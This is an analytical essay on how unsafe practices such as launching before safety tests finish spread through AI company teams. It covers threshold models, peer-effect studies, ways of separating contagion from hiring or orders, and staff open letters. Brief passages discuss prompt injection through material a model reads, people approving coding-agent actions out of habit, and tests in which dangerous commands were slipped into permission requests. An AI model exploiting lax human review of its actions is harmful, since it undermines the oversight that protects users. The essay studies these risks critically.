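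When participants could set the penalty themselves, they set it too high. The tipping point averaged 40%, and only one society in six changed. Participants even raised the penalty over time, apparently to avoid a messy transition. This suggests that a company's staff may not relax the pressure behind a bad norm even when they can see that it is bad.

Andreoni and colleagues also left the tipping point at 43% and tried to change people's expectations.

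| Change, with the tipping point at 43% | Societies that changed |
|---|---|
| None | 0 of 6 |
| Instant feedback on everyone's choices | 1 of 6 |
| Societies of 10 people instead of 20 | 3 of 6 |
| Reward for those who led a successful change | 3 of 6 |
| Public information about how preferences were shifting | 4 of 6 |
| Poll of which colour people preferred | 5 of 6 |

Since the tipping point was the same in every row, an analyst who expects a staff poll to unsettle a norm should raise the number of likely first movers in the model and keep θ unchanged. Instant feedback probably had so little effect because at first people saw almost nothing except others conforming.

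In *Policy to activate cultural change to amplify policy*, a commentary on the experiment, Efferson (2021) argues that when two camps define themselves by opposite behaviours, as some people did over face masks in the pandemic, thresholds cluster at two extremes and there may be no tipping point. If researchers at a company came to see waiting for the tests as part of who they are, and product staff felt the same about shipping, no single θ would describe a team containing both.

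### Larger meetings and reluctant people

The critical mass can be much smaller when the naming game is played in groups instead of pairs. In one such model, a speaker proposes a name to a group. If every listener already knows the name, the group settles on it with probability β, which measures how readily people give up the alternative. Otherwise, any listeners who didn't know the name add it to the ones they know.

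In an extreme case, simulated on contact records from a French high school with 327 people in groups of two to five, one committed person overturned the established name in about 95% of runs at β = 0.336. At β = 1, where a group always settles if it can, the lone dissenter failed. Reluctance to settle helps the minority here because people who don't settle keep both names in use, so the new one survives long enough to spread. If β is very low, though, neither name becomes dominant.

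The range of β in which a small minority could take over narrowed as groups grew from two people to five, then widened again in much larger groups. Larger groups are harder to bring to unanimity, but more people convert each time one reaches it.

Every member of a group had to know the name, which is about as strict as a condition can be, yet a minority of 0.3% prevailed. So a tiny critical mass in a population is not evidence that its groups have low thresholds. The model suits practices that a person can keep side by side, such as waiting for the tests on large releases and skipping them on small ones, but it is a poor guide where people must commit to one practice.

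### Asking people for their own thresholds

In ordinary life, we see each person decide at only one level of peer adoption. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) instead asked 399 people for a decision at every level. Participants could take a guaranteed 100 points or "adopt" a product, which meant drawing a ball from an urn of 40 and winning 300 points if it was blue. For each product, they said what they would do if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers adopted it, and real money depended on their answers.

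About 93% of the answers fitted a threshold, meaning, for example, that someone who would adopt with two adopting peers would also adopt with three. The thresholds varied widely with the product. When all the balls were visible and 90% were blue, people willing to adopt at all required an average of 0.30 adopting peers out of four. When only half the balls were blue, the average was 1.83. Hiding the colours of half the balls in the 90% blue urn raised the average from 0.30 to 1.59 and cut the share of people who would adopt with at most one adopting peer from 83% to 36%.

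Four peers plus the person deciding make a group of five, so 1.83 peers is about 37% of the whole group. That is an average of individual thresholds, and in every condition some people needed no adopters while others would never adopt. The two-threshold rule ignores this variation because it has everyone respond to a group at the same θ. The direction of the effect is still useful. If an early launch is obviously profitable and the remaining tests look redundant, a single adopter may be enough for many people. If nobody knows what the tests will find, more of them will look to their colleagues first.

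The participants were strangers whose choices mattered only as information about the urn. Nobody could blame or shun an early adopter, so the experiment by Lazzaro and colleagues probably captures how people judge a colleague's credibility better than how they judge the risk of acting alone.

### One friend or two

The strongest evidence outside the laboratory that several sources matter comes from a marketing campaign. In *Complex Contagion in Social Networks*, Lee, Lazer and Riedl (2025) analyzed about 2.5 million people from a network of 48 million mobile-phone customers. They randomly exposed people to one or two friends who had been encouraged to share a mobile-data coupon, then compared who redeemed it.

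Within a week, having one friend who had taken up the offer raised a person's chance of redeeming the coupon by about 1 percentage point, and having two raised it by about 6 points. If the friends had acted independently, as in a simple contagion, two would have added just under 2 points. Because the encouragement was random, this is hard to explain by similarity between friends. Lee and colleagues found the same kind of reinforcement when they looked at only the first six hours.

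One friend did have an effect, however, so the smooth rule describes this result better than a strict threshold of two. Two adopters had six times the effect of one, which corresponds to an exponent ν of about 2.6. With only two levels of exposure, we can't tell whether the effect would keep increasing with a third adopter.

The result also fits badly with a threshold set as a share of everyone a person knows. People in the data had about 65 contacts on average, so two adopters would be about 3% of them. Either the number of adopters mattered more than the share, or most contacts were irrelevant to the decision. The second possibility is a reason to define groups narrowly before estimating θ for a launch team.

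Lee and colleagues warn about inferring thresholds from growth curves. In their simulations, behaviours with reinforcement usually spread at an ordinary exponential rate, because few people meet two adopters while adopters are rare. Exponential growth therefore doesn't prove that one colleague's example is enough to make someone adopt a practice.

Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2020) used maps of village friendships to choose which farmers in Malawi to train in a new planting method, and followed adoption in 200 villages over three years. Their results are consistent with many farmers also needing to learn from more than one person, so the method can stall in a village where the trained farmers are poorly placed in the friendship network. A planting method is more like a working practice than a coupon is, but farmers can try one without a committee's approval.

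### Misconduct among co-workers

Two studies of workplaces come nearer to the subject of unsafe norms, since both concern people breaking rules after a change of colleagues.

*Is Fraud Contagious?*, a 2018 paper by Stephen Dimmock, William Gerken and Nathaniel Graham, examines misconduct among American financial advisers whose firms merged. A merger gives advisers new co-workers they didn't choose, and these co-workers differ between branches of the same firm. Comparing branches within a merger controls for much of what the whole firm shares, such as its new management. Advisers were about 37% more likely to commit misconduct if a new co-worker had a history of it, and the effect was stronger between demographically similar colleagues.

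Edika Quispe-Torreblanca and Neil Stewart studied about 35,000 officers and staff of London's Metropolitan Police in *Causal peer effects in police misconduct* (2019). They estimated peer effects from the changes in peer misconduct when officers moved between groups. A 10% rise in peers' earlier misconduct raised an officer's own later misconduct by about 8%. Both figures are relative to existing levels, not percentage points.

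These designs identify the average influence of colleagues and deal with selection and shared causes better than a simple comparison of good and bad offices, but they don't locate a threshold. The police estimate is a roughly proportional response, but such an average can hide a jump. Suppose teams of ten are equally likely to contain zero, one, two, three or four offenders, and the other members' misconduct rate is 0% with up to two offenders and 10% with three or more. A straight line fitted to those rates rises by three percentage points per offender, which wrongly implies that the first offender matters as much as the third.

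Even so, the adviser study casts doubt on a high threshold for this sort of behaviour. Offenders are a small minority in most offices, yet new colleagues with a record of misconduct still affected how their coworkers behaved. An adviser can mislead a client without anyone else's approval, much as an engineer can mark a test as passed after barely looking at it. For shortcuts that people can take alone, the smooth rule with ν near 1 is a sensible starting point. An early launch needs other people to sign off, so a group has more opportunity to stop it.

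### Groups of AI agents

AI agents now do much of the work in the leading labs, and they may have tipping points too. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (2025), Ariel Flint Ashery, Luca Maria Aiello and Andrea Baronchelli ran the naming game with language models. The agents met in pairs, remembered recent meetings and received a reward when their choices matched. Shared conventions emerged without central instruction, and committed minorities could overturn them, but the size of minority required differed between models and depended on which convention was in place. So the human figure of 25% doesn't carry over to present agents, and neither do the figures from this experiment, because its models are now old. A lab could measure its own agents far more easily than its staff. It can start fresh copies of the same agent team with zero, one, two or more adopters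 and record what the others do each time, whereas a human team would remember the earlier trials.

### A range for θ

For a practice like early launching, a defensible range for θ is 20% to 50%, with 30% to 40% most plausible, though this is a judgement from indirect evidence. The naming experiment suggests a little over 20% when the old convention has nothing in its favour. In Andreoni and colleagues' societies, norms tipped easily when the threshold was 30% and held when it was 43%. Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues conclude that studies of single groups point to 30–40%. A threshold above 50% would mean holding out against a majority of one's own team, which people usually do only for a strong reason.

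Changes in what people gain or lose by defecting move θ within the range, and sometimes out of it. If managers reward fast releases, b rises and the share at which defecting is worthwhile falls. If the first engineer to sign off on an untested release would carry the blame, p rises and the share moves towards 50%. *Tipping pro-environmental norm diffusion at scale* (2021) presents a threshold model in which the same intervention can tip a population, do very little or provoke a backlash, depending on people's preferences and how burdensome the behaviour is for them. An estimate for one practice shouldn't be reused for another just because the team is the same.

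Estimates of the threshold can be too high when colleagues don't notice every adopter. If θ is 30% but colleagues notice only two of every three adopters, a nine-person team will need four or five adopters to reach the threshold. An analyst working from complete release records would then estimate θ at around half the team.

Nearly all of this evidence leaves out seniority, because the experiments gave participants equal power. The model could include it by giving some people more weight. Suppose a team of nine has a lead whose view counts as much as three engineers', for a total weight of 11. The lead and one engineer make up 4/11 of the weight, or 36%, while three engineers without the lead make up 27%. If θ is 33%, reaching it takes either the lead and one engineer or four engineers without the lead. The lead's weight of three doesn't come from any of these studies, so it also needs a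 range. Interviews about whose objections have delayed a release would be a reasonable source.

Once the analyst has a range for θ, they should run the whole calculation at several values in it and keep the answers separate, because averaging them could produce a result that no value of θ would give. The next table lists the results for several values of θ, with a personal threshold of 50%. The critical masses are for the large population in groups of eight, and the last two columns give the final number of adopters in the twelve-person lab when persons 1 and 2 start.

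| θ | Adopters needed in a team of five | Adopters needed in a team of nine | Critical mass, groups of eight | Lab as it is | Lab with person 9 in the launch group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 | 2 | 1.3% | 12 | 12 |
| 30% | 2 | 3 | 8.3% | 8 | 12 |
| 40% | 2 | 4 | 20% | 8 | 5 |
| 50% | 3 | 5 | 20% | 2 | 2 |

As before, inviting person 9 to the launch group has opposite effects at thresholds of 30% and 40%, but it makes no difference at either end of the range. A row at 60% is worth adding for a practice with powerful opponents. At that threshold, a group of eight needs five adopters and the critical mass rises to about 35%.

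In a team of five, a threshold between 20% and 50% means one, two or three adopters, so there are only three cases to run. It may therefore be easier to ask staff how many colleagues would have to sign off before the rest went along than to ask for a percentage.

The analyst should also run each case with a softer threshold, like the one in Wan and colleagues' model, which matches the coupon experiment better than an on-off rule does. As with person 8 and the research team, occasional adoption below the threshold can make the strict rule reasonably accurate for next month but inaccurate for next year, so the analyst should state the forecast period along with the value of θ.

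## Telling contagion from hiring, orders, shared pressure and habit

A threshold estimated from company records means little unless the practice spread from person to person. Suppose three teams that used to wait for their safety tests all begin launching early within the same quarter. One team may have influenced the others, or they may have hired similar people, received the same instruction or faced the same deadline. Each team may also have decided on its own, after a run of trouble-free releases, that the final tests weren't needed.

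*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) illustrates the problem with a question parents ask: if your friend Joey jumped off a bridge, would you jump too? Ian, the child being asked, might say yes because Joey's example inspires him, because the two met through a thrill-seeking club, or because both are standing on a bridge that is collapsing. Restraining Joey would help stop Ian only if Joey's example influences him. Similarly, persuading one team to wait for its tests will change what other teams do only if that team influences them.

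### Hiring, orders and shared pressure

Similar people tend to form ties, a tendency network researchers call homophily. In a company, hiring alone can produce it, and it can look very much like a group threshold. Suppose half of a company's nine-person teams hire only hurried engineers, who each launch early at 60% of releases, and the other half hire only careful ones, who do so at 10%. Everyone decides independently. An analyst who knows nothing about the hiring counts how many of an engineer's eight teammates launched early at one release, then checks whether the engineer launched early at the next.

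| Teammates who launched early | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the engineer launches early next time | 10% | 11% | 21% | 49% | 59% |

An engineer is more than twice as likely to launch early with three early-launching teammates as with two, although nobody has influenced anybody. A team with one early launcher is almost certainly careful, and a team with three is probably hurried, so the count indicates which kind of engineer is on the team. Departures can also mislead, since the share of early launchers on a team rises when careful engineers leave.

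Orders can produce a jump in adoption as sudden as a cascade. Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, originally asked its user to approve each action. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an alternative in which an automated check reviews the actions, and reports that Garner Health used central settings to make this the default for all 550 of its employees. A chart of how those employees supervised the agent might show a steep rise in automated review that was not caused by colleagues' example. The effects of an order should follow reporting lines, so people under other managers would carry on as before even if they shared groups with adopters. Unwritten orders are harder to identify, because a manager who praises only the fastest teams, for example, may leave no instruction for an analyst to find.

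Under shared pressure, teams with no members in common can change in the same week. If one contractor runs the final tests for five teams and falls behind, all five may start releasing before the results arrive, while teams with other contractors keep waiting. Which contractor a team uses would then predict adoption better than which groups its members belong to. The practice should also fade once the contractor catches up, unless something else has begun to sustain it.

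### Drift through repeated success

People can also relax a rule because breaking it has not yet hurt them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" for this pattern while studying how NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts how officials repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the rubber seals in the joints of the booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged seals on earlier flights, but each safe return made the damage easier to accept. Firm rules came to seem like suggestions, which is how Wright describes the general pattern. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven crew members.

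In December 2025 the security researcher Johann Rehberger applied the idea to companies that build AI products. Willison (2025), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, quotes his argument that these companies treat the output of language models as reliable even though it isn't, particularly when an attacker can hide instructions in the material a model reads. Most of the time nothing goes wrong, so companies let the systems take more consequential actions and drop human oversight because "it worked last time". Rehberger argues that they mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security. He describes a mechanism but doesn't measure how quickly companies relax.

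A small calculation shows how drift could work for early launches. Suppose an engineer starts with the impression that the final tests find a serious problem in one release out of ten, and gives that impression as much weight as ten releases of experience. After n further releases in which the tests find nothing, the engineer's estimate is

1/(10 + n).

If the engineer stops waiting once the estimate falls to 5%, the wait lasts ten clean releases, which takes ten months for a team that releases monthly and ten weeks for one that releases weekly. But if the true rate is 10%, as the engineer first thought, the first ten releases will still be clean for about 35% of teams. Those teams will drop a useful safeguard because they were lucky, and may not find out what the tests would have caught.

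In this model, an engineer starts launching early after seeing enough clean releases, whereas under a group threshold the engineer starts once enough colleagues have. The two are easy to confuse within a team, because teammates see the same releases and may all lose patience at about the same time. They are easier to tell apart when an inexperienced engineer joins a team of early launchers. The newcomer should follow the team within a release or two if its example matters, but should wait through many releases if only personal experience does. A serious failure elsewhere in the company should also interrupt drift among everyone who hears of it, whereas a group norm might survive the news because colleagues still expect one another to launch early.

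Drift and group thresholds can also work together. Suppose the nine members of a team have different tolerances for risk and, left to themselves, would start launching early at releases 6, 9, 12 and so on up to 30. With a group threshold of one third, drift produces the first three adopters by release 12, and the other six follow at release 13 instead of over the next 18 releases. New staff can then pick up the practice without first having a run of good luck themselves. The LessWrong post *normalization of deviance* gives a familiar version of this, in which a boss tells an employee to do one thing but expects the employee to do what the coworkers all do instead.

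### Approving an agent's actions out of habit

The supervision of AI agents is a good setting in which to look for drift, because one person may make hundreds of small safety decisions in a row, mostly without consequences. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions of Claude Code let it act without any approval in about 20% of sessions. That share rose gradually with experience, to over 40% among people with around 750 sessions.

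Growing trust could explain this pattern, but there are other explanations. Claude Code required manual approval by default, so some users may have been changing a setting they never wanted. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been unusually trusting from the start. Experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users, so many of them seem to have switched from approving actions in advance to watching and stepping in.

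The experiment that Anthropic ran before changing the default provides the stronger evidence of inattention. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

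Colleagues' example probably did not cause this decline, since the testers were working in a study environment rather than in their own teams. But the decline may reflect boredom as much as confidence gained from repeated success, and the testers had no real project to damage. Anthropic was also making a case for its automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of permission requests, though most are probably harmless, and reject 39% of the agent's longer plans. So the habit seems to depend on what a person is asked to approve. A launch review is more like a plan than like the fiftieth permission request of the day, so the 5% figure would be a poor estimate of how carefully people read launch reviews.

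Growth figures alone would not be enough to identify the mechanism either. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without approval, and the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Individual habit could produce that rise, but so could coworkers sharing settings files.

### How far similarity inflates contagion

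*Distinguishing influence-based contagion from homophily-driven diffusion in dynamic networks* (Aral, Muchnik and Sundararajan, 2009) measured how much apparent contagion comes from similarity between contacts. The study followed the adoption of a new mobile service, Yahoo! Go, among 27.4 million users of Yahoo's instant messenger for about five months. Adoption looked contagious in the raw data. The percentage of contacts who had adopted the service was five times as high for adopters as for other people, and friends tended to adopt within two days of each other.

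Aral and colleagues then matched each person who had an adopter friend with someone who had none but was equally likely to have one, based on 46 characteristics such as age, location, type of phone and reading habits. In the first comparison, people with an adopter friend were about nine times as likely to adopt as randomly chosen users, but only about three times as likely as their matches. Over the whole period, influence could account for at most 49.8% of the adoptions by people with adopter friends.

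In the comparison with random users, influence seemed to reinforce itself, with each additional adopter friend adding more than the one before. After matching, each added no more than the one before. Groups with many adopters had looked more persuasive because their members were more alike. The comparison with random users also exaggerated influence most in the early stage, because the first adopters were especially similar to one another. An analyst of a lab would often be studying that stage.

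Matching can adjust only for recorded characteristics. Shalizi and Thomas prove that if an unrecorded trait affects both whom people associate with and what they do, observational data cannot separate influence from similarity without strong further assumptions. For example, if impatient people tend to work together, a colleague's early launch is evidence that the people who chose to work with them are also impatient, and so will launch early too. This is true whether or not the colleague's example has any effect, and observing the same people repeatedly does not solve the problem.

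An analyst at a company could estimate peer influence more accurately by recording what staff did in earlier jobs and teams. Easley, Patacchini and Rojas (2020), in *Multidimensional diffusion processes in dynamic online networks*, found that ignoring people's previous adoption decisions led to a significant overestimate of peer influence. Matching people on preferences inferred from those decisions reduced the estimate more than matching on the decisions themselves.

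Another check, described by Shalizi and Thomas, estimates the apparent effect of someone who is just as similar to a person but can't have influenced them, and counts only an effect beyond that as contagion. At a company, future teammates could serve as this comparison. If an engineer's practice this year matches that of people who will join the team next year, before they have met, the match measures how strongly the team attracts people of one kind. An analyst would credit the team's influence only if current teammates resembled each other clearly more than that.

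### Reading the mechanism from the order of adoption

Other methods try to infer how a practice spread from the order in which people adopted it. In *Distinguishing simple and complex contagion processes on networks*, Cencetti, Contreras and colleagues (2023) simulated several kinds of contagion on real contact records, including records from a workplace, a hospital and several schools. Well-connected people tend to adopt early in a simple contagion because they meet more adopters, but they may adopt late if the threshold is a share of contacts, because they then need more adopters. Cencetti and colleagues therefore measured how adoption order related to each person's number of contacts and to the number of three-person groups they belonged to.

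They trained a program on these measures to tell simple, threshold and group contagion apart. It classified 84% of cases correctly when they mixed nine networks, and 85% when they trained it on artificial networks resembling the workplace and tested it on the real one. Accuracy stayed above 70% when they could observe only a randomly chosen fifth of the people. It fell more when they knew only the first adopters, so the method would be least dependable early on, when a company would most want a warning.

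In *Extended Persistent Homology Distinguishes Simple and Complex Contagions with High Accuracy*, Shamsaddini and Rahimian (2025) look instead at loops, which are chains of links that lead back to where they began. They label each person with the step at which that person adopted, and define a loop's length as the difference between its latest and earliest steps. In the twelve-person lab's first run, persons 3, 4 and 5 all adopted in the same round, so the loop joining them has length zero. If a simple contagion starts with one person in a ring of eight and moves one link per step in both directions, it reaches the person opposite after four steps, so the loop has length four. Complex contagion tends to have shorter loops because it relies on close-knit clusters.

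Large networks contain many overlapping loops. The method, which comes from a branch of mathematics called topology, treats all the starters as a single point, finds a set of independent loops, and averages their lengths. A program then classifies the spread from that average alone. Shamsaddini and Rahimian trained the program on simulated spreads in two networks and tested it on a third. It was right at least 90% of the time, compared with about 60% for Cencetti and colleagues' measure based only on contacts. The comparison left out the Cencetti team's measures of group membership, so it doesn't show that loops are better for finding group contagion.

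The method has particular trouble with high thresholds. Shamsaddini and Rahimian gave people a small chance of adopting after contact with a single adopter, as in Eckles and colleagues' model. When the threshold was seven or more contacts, people rarely reached it, so most adoptions came from those chance events and the spread looked like simple contagion. They also used only links between pairs, and they set thresholds as numbers of contacts, not shares of them.

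For an analyst of AI companies, a larger problem is that all of these categories are forms of contagion. Cencetti and colleagues' program has no category for orders, so if managers order early launches and the best-connected staff hear first, it might well report simple contagion. *Distinguishing mechanisms of social contagion from local network view* (Andres, Ódor and colleagues, 2024) partly addresses this by adding spontaneous adoption, which happens regardless of what a person's contacts do. Its method needs only the adoption times of a person and that person's contacts. On simulated random networks of 1,000 people, with the strength of each mechanism already known, the method chose correctly among the three explanations 87% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing.

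In that model, however, spontaneous adoption is equally likely at every step. A deadline makes many people adopt at once, and under drift the chance of adoption rises with each clean release. A program trained on a constant chance could misclassify either as contagion. Before relying on a classification, an analyst should simulate orders, deadlines and drift on the company's own groups and check how the program labels them.

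### Teams in which a practice spreads easily

Even when a practice is contagious, analysts can overestimate the role of reinforcement. St-Onge, Hébert-Dufresne and Allard (2023), in *Nonlinear bias toward complex contagion in uncertain transmission settings*, studied simple contagion in groups that differ in how easily it spreads. Within any one group, two adopters have exactly twice the effect of one. But the practice probably spreads easily in a group that already has many adopters, so an analyst who assumes that all groups are alike will wrongly conclude that each adopter becomes more persuasive as the number of adopters grows.

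With two kinds of group, this can create a false threshold. Suppose each adopter influences a colleague at a rate of 1 in 99% of teams and at a rate of 10 in the other 1%, perhaps because those few teams discuss every release in an open channel. Early in the spread, St-Onge and colleagues' formula gives the average rate per adopter in teams with i adopters as

(99 + 10^i) / (99 + 10^(i−1)).

This comes to about 1.1 with one adopter, 1.8 with two, 5.5 with three and 9.2 with four. The practice appears to become persuasive only once it has about three adopters, although no one in any team requires a third adopter before taking it up.

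St-Onge and colleagues also simulated simple contagion on contact records from a high school and emails from a research institution, where some groups interacted much more than others. When they ignored those differences in estimating how the influence of several adopters combined, they wrongly found reinforcement in every simulation. This should lower confidence in any threshold estimated by pooling records from different teams. Comparing each team with itself at different times helps. Experiments that leave the number of adopters around a person to chance, as the coupon study largely did, are much less prone to this error.

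The false reinforcement is stable early in a spread but breaks down once many people have adopted the practice, because by then even teams where it spreads slowly have plenty of adopters. A model fitted to the early data will therefore predict explosive growth that doesn't happen, so an analyst should use it only for short forecasts and refit it as new data come in. If the apparent effect of extra adopters weakens as the practice becomes common, differences between teams are a more likely explanation than a threshold.

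### What to look for in a company's records

Staff transfers can separate these explanations better than a growth curve can, especially when the company decides who moves. People who choose their new team may pick one that already suits them, which is why the study of financial advisers relied on mergers. A change of manager also helps, because it can change the orders a team receives while leaving most of its members in place. But a new manager may bring in former colleagues, so the analyst should look at what existing staff do before many new people arrive.

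The table shows the pattern to expect if each explanation acts alone. Testing any of them requires a dated record of what each person approved at each release, and the last column lists the minimum an analyst would need beyond that record. When two explanations predict the same thing in one column, they usually differ in another.

| Explanation | Adoption dates, team by team | Transfers of staff | Change of manager | Least additional data |
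|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group threshold | A few adopters for some time, then most of the team within a release or two; teams that share enough members follow | One arriving adopter has no effect unless the team then reaches its threshold | Little effect unless it moves the team across its threshold | Dated membership of every group |
| Simple contagion | Adoption follows contact with any adopter, with no minimum number | Even one arriving adopter makes colleagues more likely to adopt | Little effect beyond the manager's own example | Dated records of who works with whom |
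| Hiring and departures | A team's share of adopters changes when people join or leave, and hardly at all in between | Movers keep their old practice, and their new teammates keep theirs | Gradual change as the new manager replaces staff | Joining and leaving dates, and each person's practice before joining |
| Orders | All teams under one manager switch soon after an instruction | Movers follow the new manager's rule, whatever their teammates did before | Rapid change if the new manager's instructions differ | Reporting lines and dated instructions |
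| Shared deadline or contractor | Affected teams switch together, even with no members in common, and may switch back together | Movers change only if their new team faces different pressure | No change while the pressure continues | Each team's deadlines and contractors |
| Drift through repeated success | Teams with the most clean releases switch first; a serious failure interrupts the trend | Experienced movers keep their habit; inexperienced ones wait for their own run of clean releases | Little effect | Each person's release history and the dates of known failures |

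## What the record shows inside AI companies

AI companies don't publish dated records of who approved which release, so outsiders can't run the tests that would best distinguish contagion from rival explanations. They have to rely on open letters, resignations and dismissals. Three of the letters drew hundreds of signatures from AI companies' own staff, which outsiders can count. Signing a letter once isn't strictly a practice, because a practice is a repeated way of working. But a group threshold could still apply if an engineer who would never sign alone signs readily once a third of the team has.

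### The letter nearly everyone at OpenAI signed

On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. By Monday morning, about 500 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which was offering them jobs, unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The total passed 700 within about a day, and Altman was back within the week. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* put OpenAI's staff at 770, so the share who had signed rose from about 65% to more than 90%.

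A group threshold predicts fast growth ending in near-unanimity when the starting share is above the critical mass, but the same pattern can arise when nobody influences anybody. Suppose every employee wanted to sign, and in each period of several hours 65% of those who hadn't yet signed did so. The total would be 500 after one period, about 675 after two and about 737 after three. These totals are so close to the reported ones that we can't tell from the growth which account is right.

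The public counts also began too late to show teams reaching a threshold. If 65% of a company has signed and the signers are scattered at random, about 99% of nine-person teams contain at least three signers and so have already reached a threshold of one third. Counts from Sunday night, when the letter went from a handful of names to several hundred, would have been more informative.

That December, Business Insider reported that longtime employees with a lot of equity had drafted the letter and phoned colleagues late that night to urge them to sign. It also reported that few people wanted to work at Microsoft. A phone call from a senior colleague can influence someone regardless of how many teammates have signed.

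Employees also had a financial reason to sign that did not depend on their colleagues. They had expected to sell some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, and the crisis put the sale in doubt. Everyone with shares faced the same loss at the same time.

Managers' signatures mattered too. Mira Murati, whom the board had just made interim chief executive, signed the letter, as did Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had been on the board that dismissed Altman. Once most of the staff and several leaders had signed, the missing names stood out. The penalty for standing out protected the existing norm in the experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, but here it would have pushed the last holdouts towards signing, whatever they thought of Altman.

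Some of this pressure is the kind of group influence the model describes. But employees could have signed out of loyalty, to protect their equity, because a manager had signed, or for fear of being the only one missing. Signing the threat to leave was also easier than carrying it out, and each new name made signing safer, since a board can replace five people who walk out but not 700. Because Altman returned, nobody found out how many would have left.

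### Misjudging what colleagues think

The letter of early 2026 concerned military uses of AI. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let its technology be used for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Google and OpenAI were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement Anthropic had rejected. According to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*, nearly a thousand employees of those two companies signed the letter, declaring "We Will Not Be Divided". They argued that officials were playing on each company's fear that the other would give in, a strategy that "only works if none of us know where the others stand."

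The signers were partly making a point about companies that watch their rivals, but the sentence also fits pluralistic ignorance inside a single team.

Suppose a nine-person team regularly launches before its tests are finished. Six members would privately prefer to wait, and each would say so if they expected at least two others to back them. Nobody has objected so far, so each of the six sees eight colleagues who seem content and concludes that they would be objecting alone. Each stays quiet, which misleads the other five in the same way. The team keeps launching early even though two thirds of its members oppose it.

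If only one in five people with an objection voices it, then one voiced objection suggests that about five people object. Someone who treats silence as agreement will mistakenly count only one.

Telling people the truth in private may not be enough to fix this. Suppose a manager surveys the team and tells each member confidentially that six of the nine want to wait. Each of the six now knows the number, but doesn't know that the others know it, and may still expect them to stay silent. If the manager instead shows the result in a meeting, everyone sees it and knows that the others have seen it too. Philosophers and economists call this common knowledge, which means that everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Somebody still has to speak first, but that person now has good reason to expect support.

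The best evidence that this matters comes from an experiment by Andreoni and colleagues, in which a poll led most societies to drop the old norm even though the tipping point did not change.

In 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a one-sentence declaration about the risk of extinction from AI. The Center explained that people can find it difficult to voice such concerns, and that the statement was meant to create common knowledge of how many experts shared them.

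The model would predict that signatures on the military letter encouraged more signatures, especially in teams whose members had underestimated how many colleagues agreed with them. TechRadar gives only the total, not how it grew over time, so this prediction is untested. Opinion at Google also may not have been hidden in the first place. In 2018 thousands of Google workers protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage, and Google let the contract expire. Employees who remembered that might have had a fair idea where their colleagues stood. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic was also a shock that hit everyone at once, which could have produced a thousand signatures without contagion.

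Researchers could settle the matter by asking staff, before a letter comes out, whether they agree with it and what share of their team they think agrees. The letter corrected a misjudgment if those guesses were well below the true share and rose after publication, but it only repeated what people already knew if the guesses were accurate all along.

A long list of names can also make support look wider than it is. Google has well over 100,000 employees, so even if all thousand signers had worked there, they would have been less than 1% of the staff. An engineer who sees hundreds of familiar names may think that nearly everyone agrees, even though most colleagues have never stated a view.

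### Counting signers of Pacing the Frontier

The third letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), is the best documented. Employees of several AI companies published it on 28 July 2026, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. They didn't ask any company to slow down now. The same day, akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list of signatories in *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments*. It has 1,134 names, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta.

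To turn those counts into shares, we need staff numbers, which are uncertain. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September, according to a registration filing cited in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026). Palazzolo's *OpenAI*, an organisation chart last updated in mid-July, gives roughly 4,500 for OpenAI. Fortune (2026) had reported the same figure in March, along with a plan to reach about 8,000, so the figure may have been out of date by the summer. The AI researcher Andrew Trask instead used the number of people LinkedIn listed at each company, in a tally quoted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

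| Company | Signers in the 28 July copy | Staff number | Share who signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,300 (company filing, September) | 10.1% |
| Anthropic | 533 | 5,567 (LinkedIn) | 9.6% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 4,500 (Palazzolo, July) | 7.3% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 10,473 (LinkedIn) | 3.2% |
| Google | 191 | 10,219 (LinkedIn, Google/DeepMind) | 1.9% |

LinkedIn's headcount for Anthropic is close to the company's own figure, but its headcount for OpenAI is more than twice Palazzolo's, so it can't be used to rank the companies. Anthropic's staff were three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's by LinkedIn's headcounts, but only about 1.4 times as likely by the other two. The Google row is even less reliable because its signers include people outside Google DeepMind, such as a security chief at Google Cloud. As a share of Google's whole workforce, they would be under 0.2%. Meta's 62 signers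 are also well under 1% of its tens of thousands of employees.

This uncertainty matters more for a threshold than for an average. If OpenAI's signers were scattered at random among nine-person teams, about 2.4% of teams would reach a one-third threshold, or three signers, at a share of 7.3%, but only about 0.2% would at a share of 3.2%. Roughly halving the share therefore makes such teams about ten times rarer.

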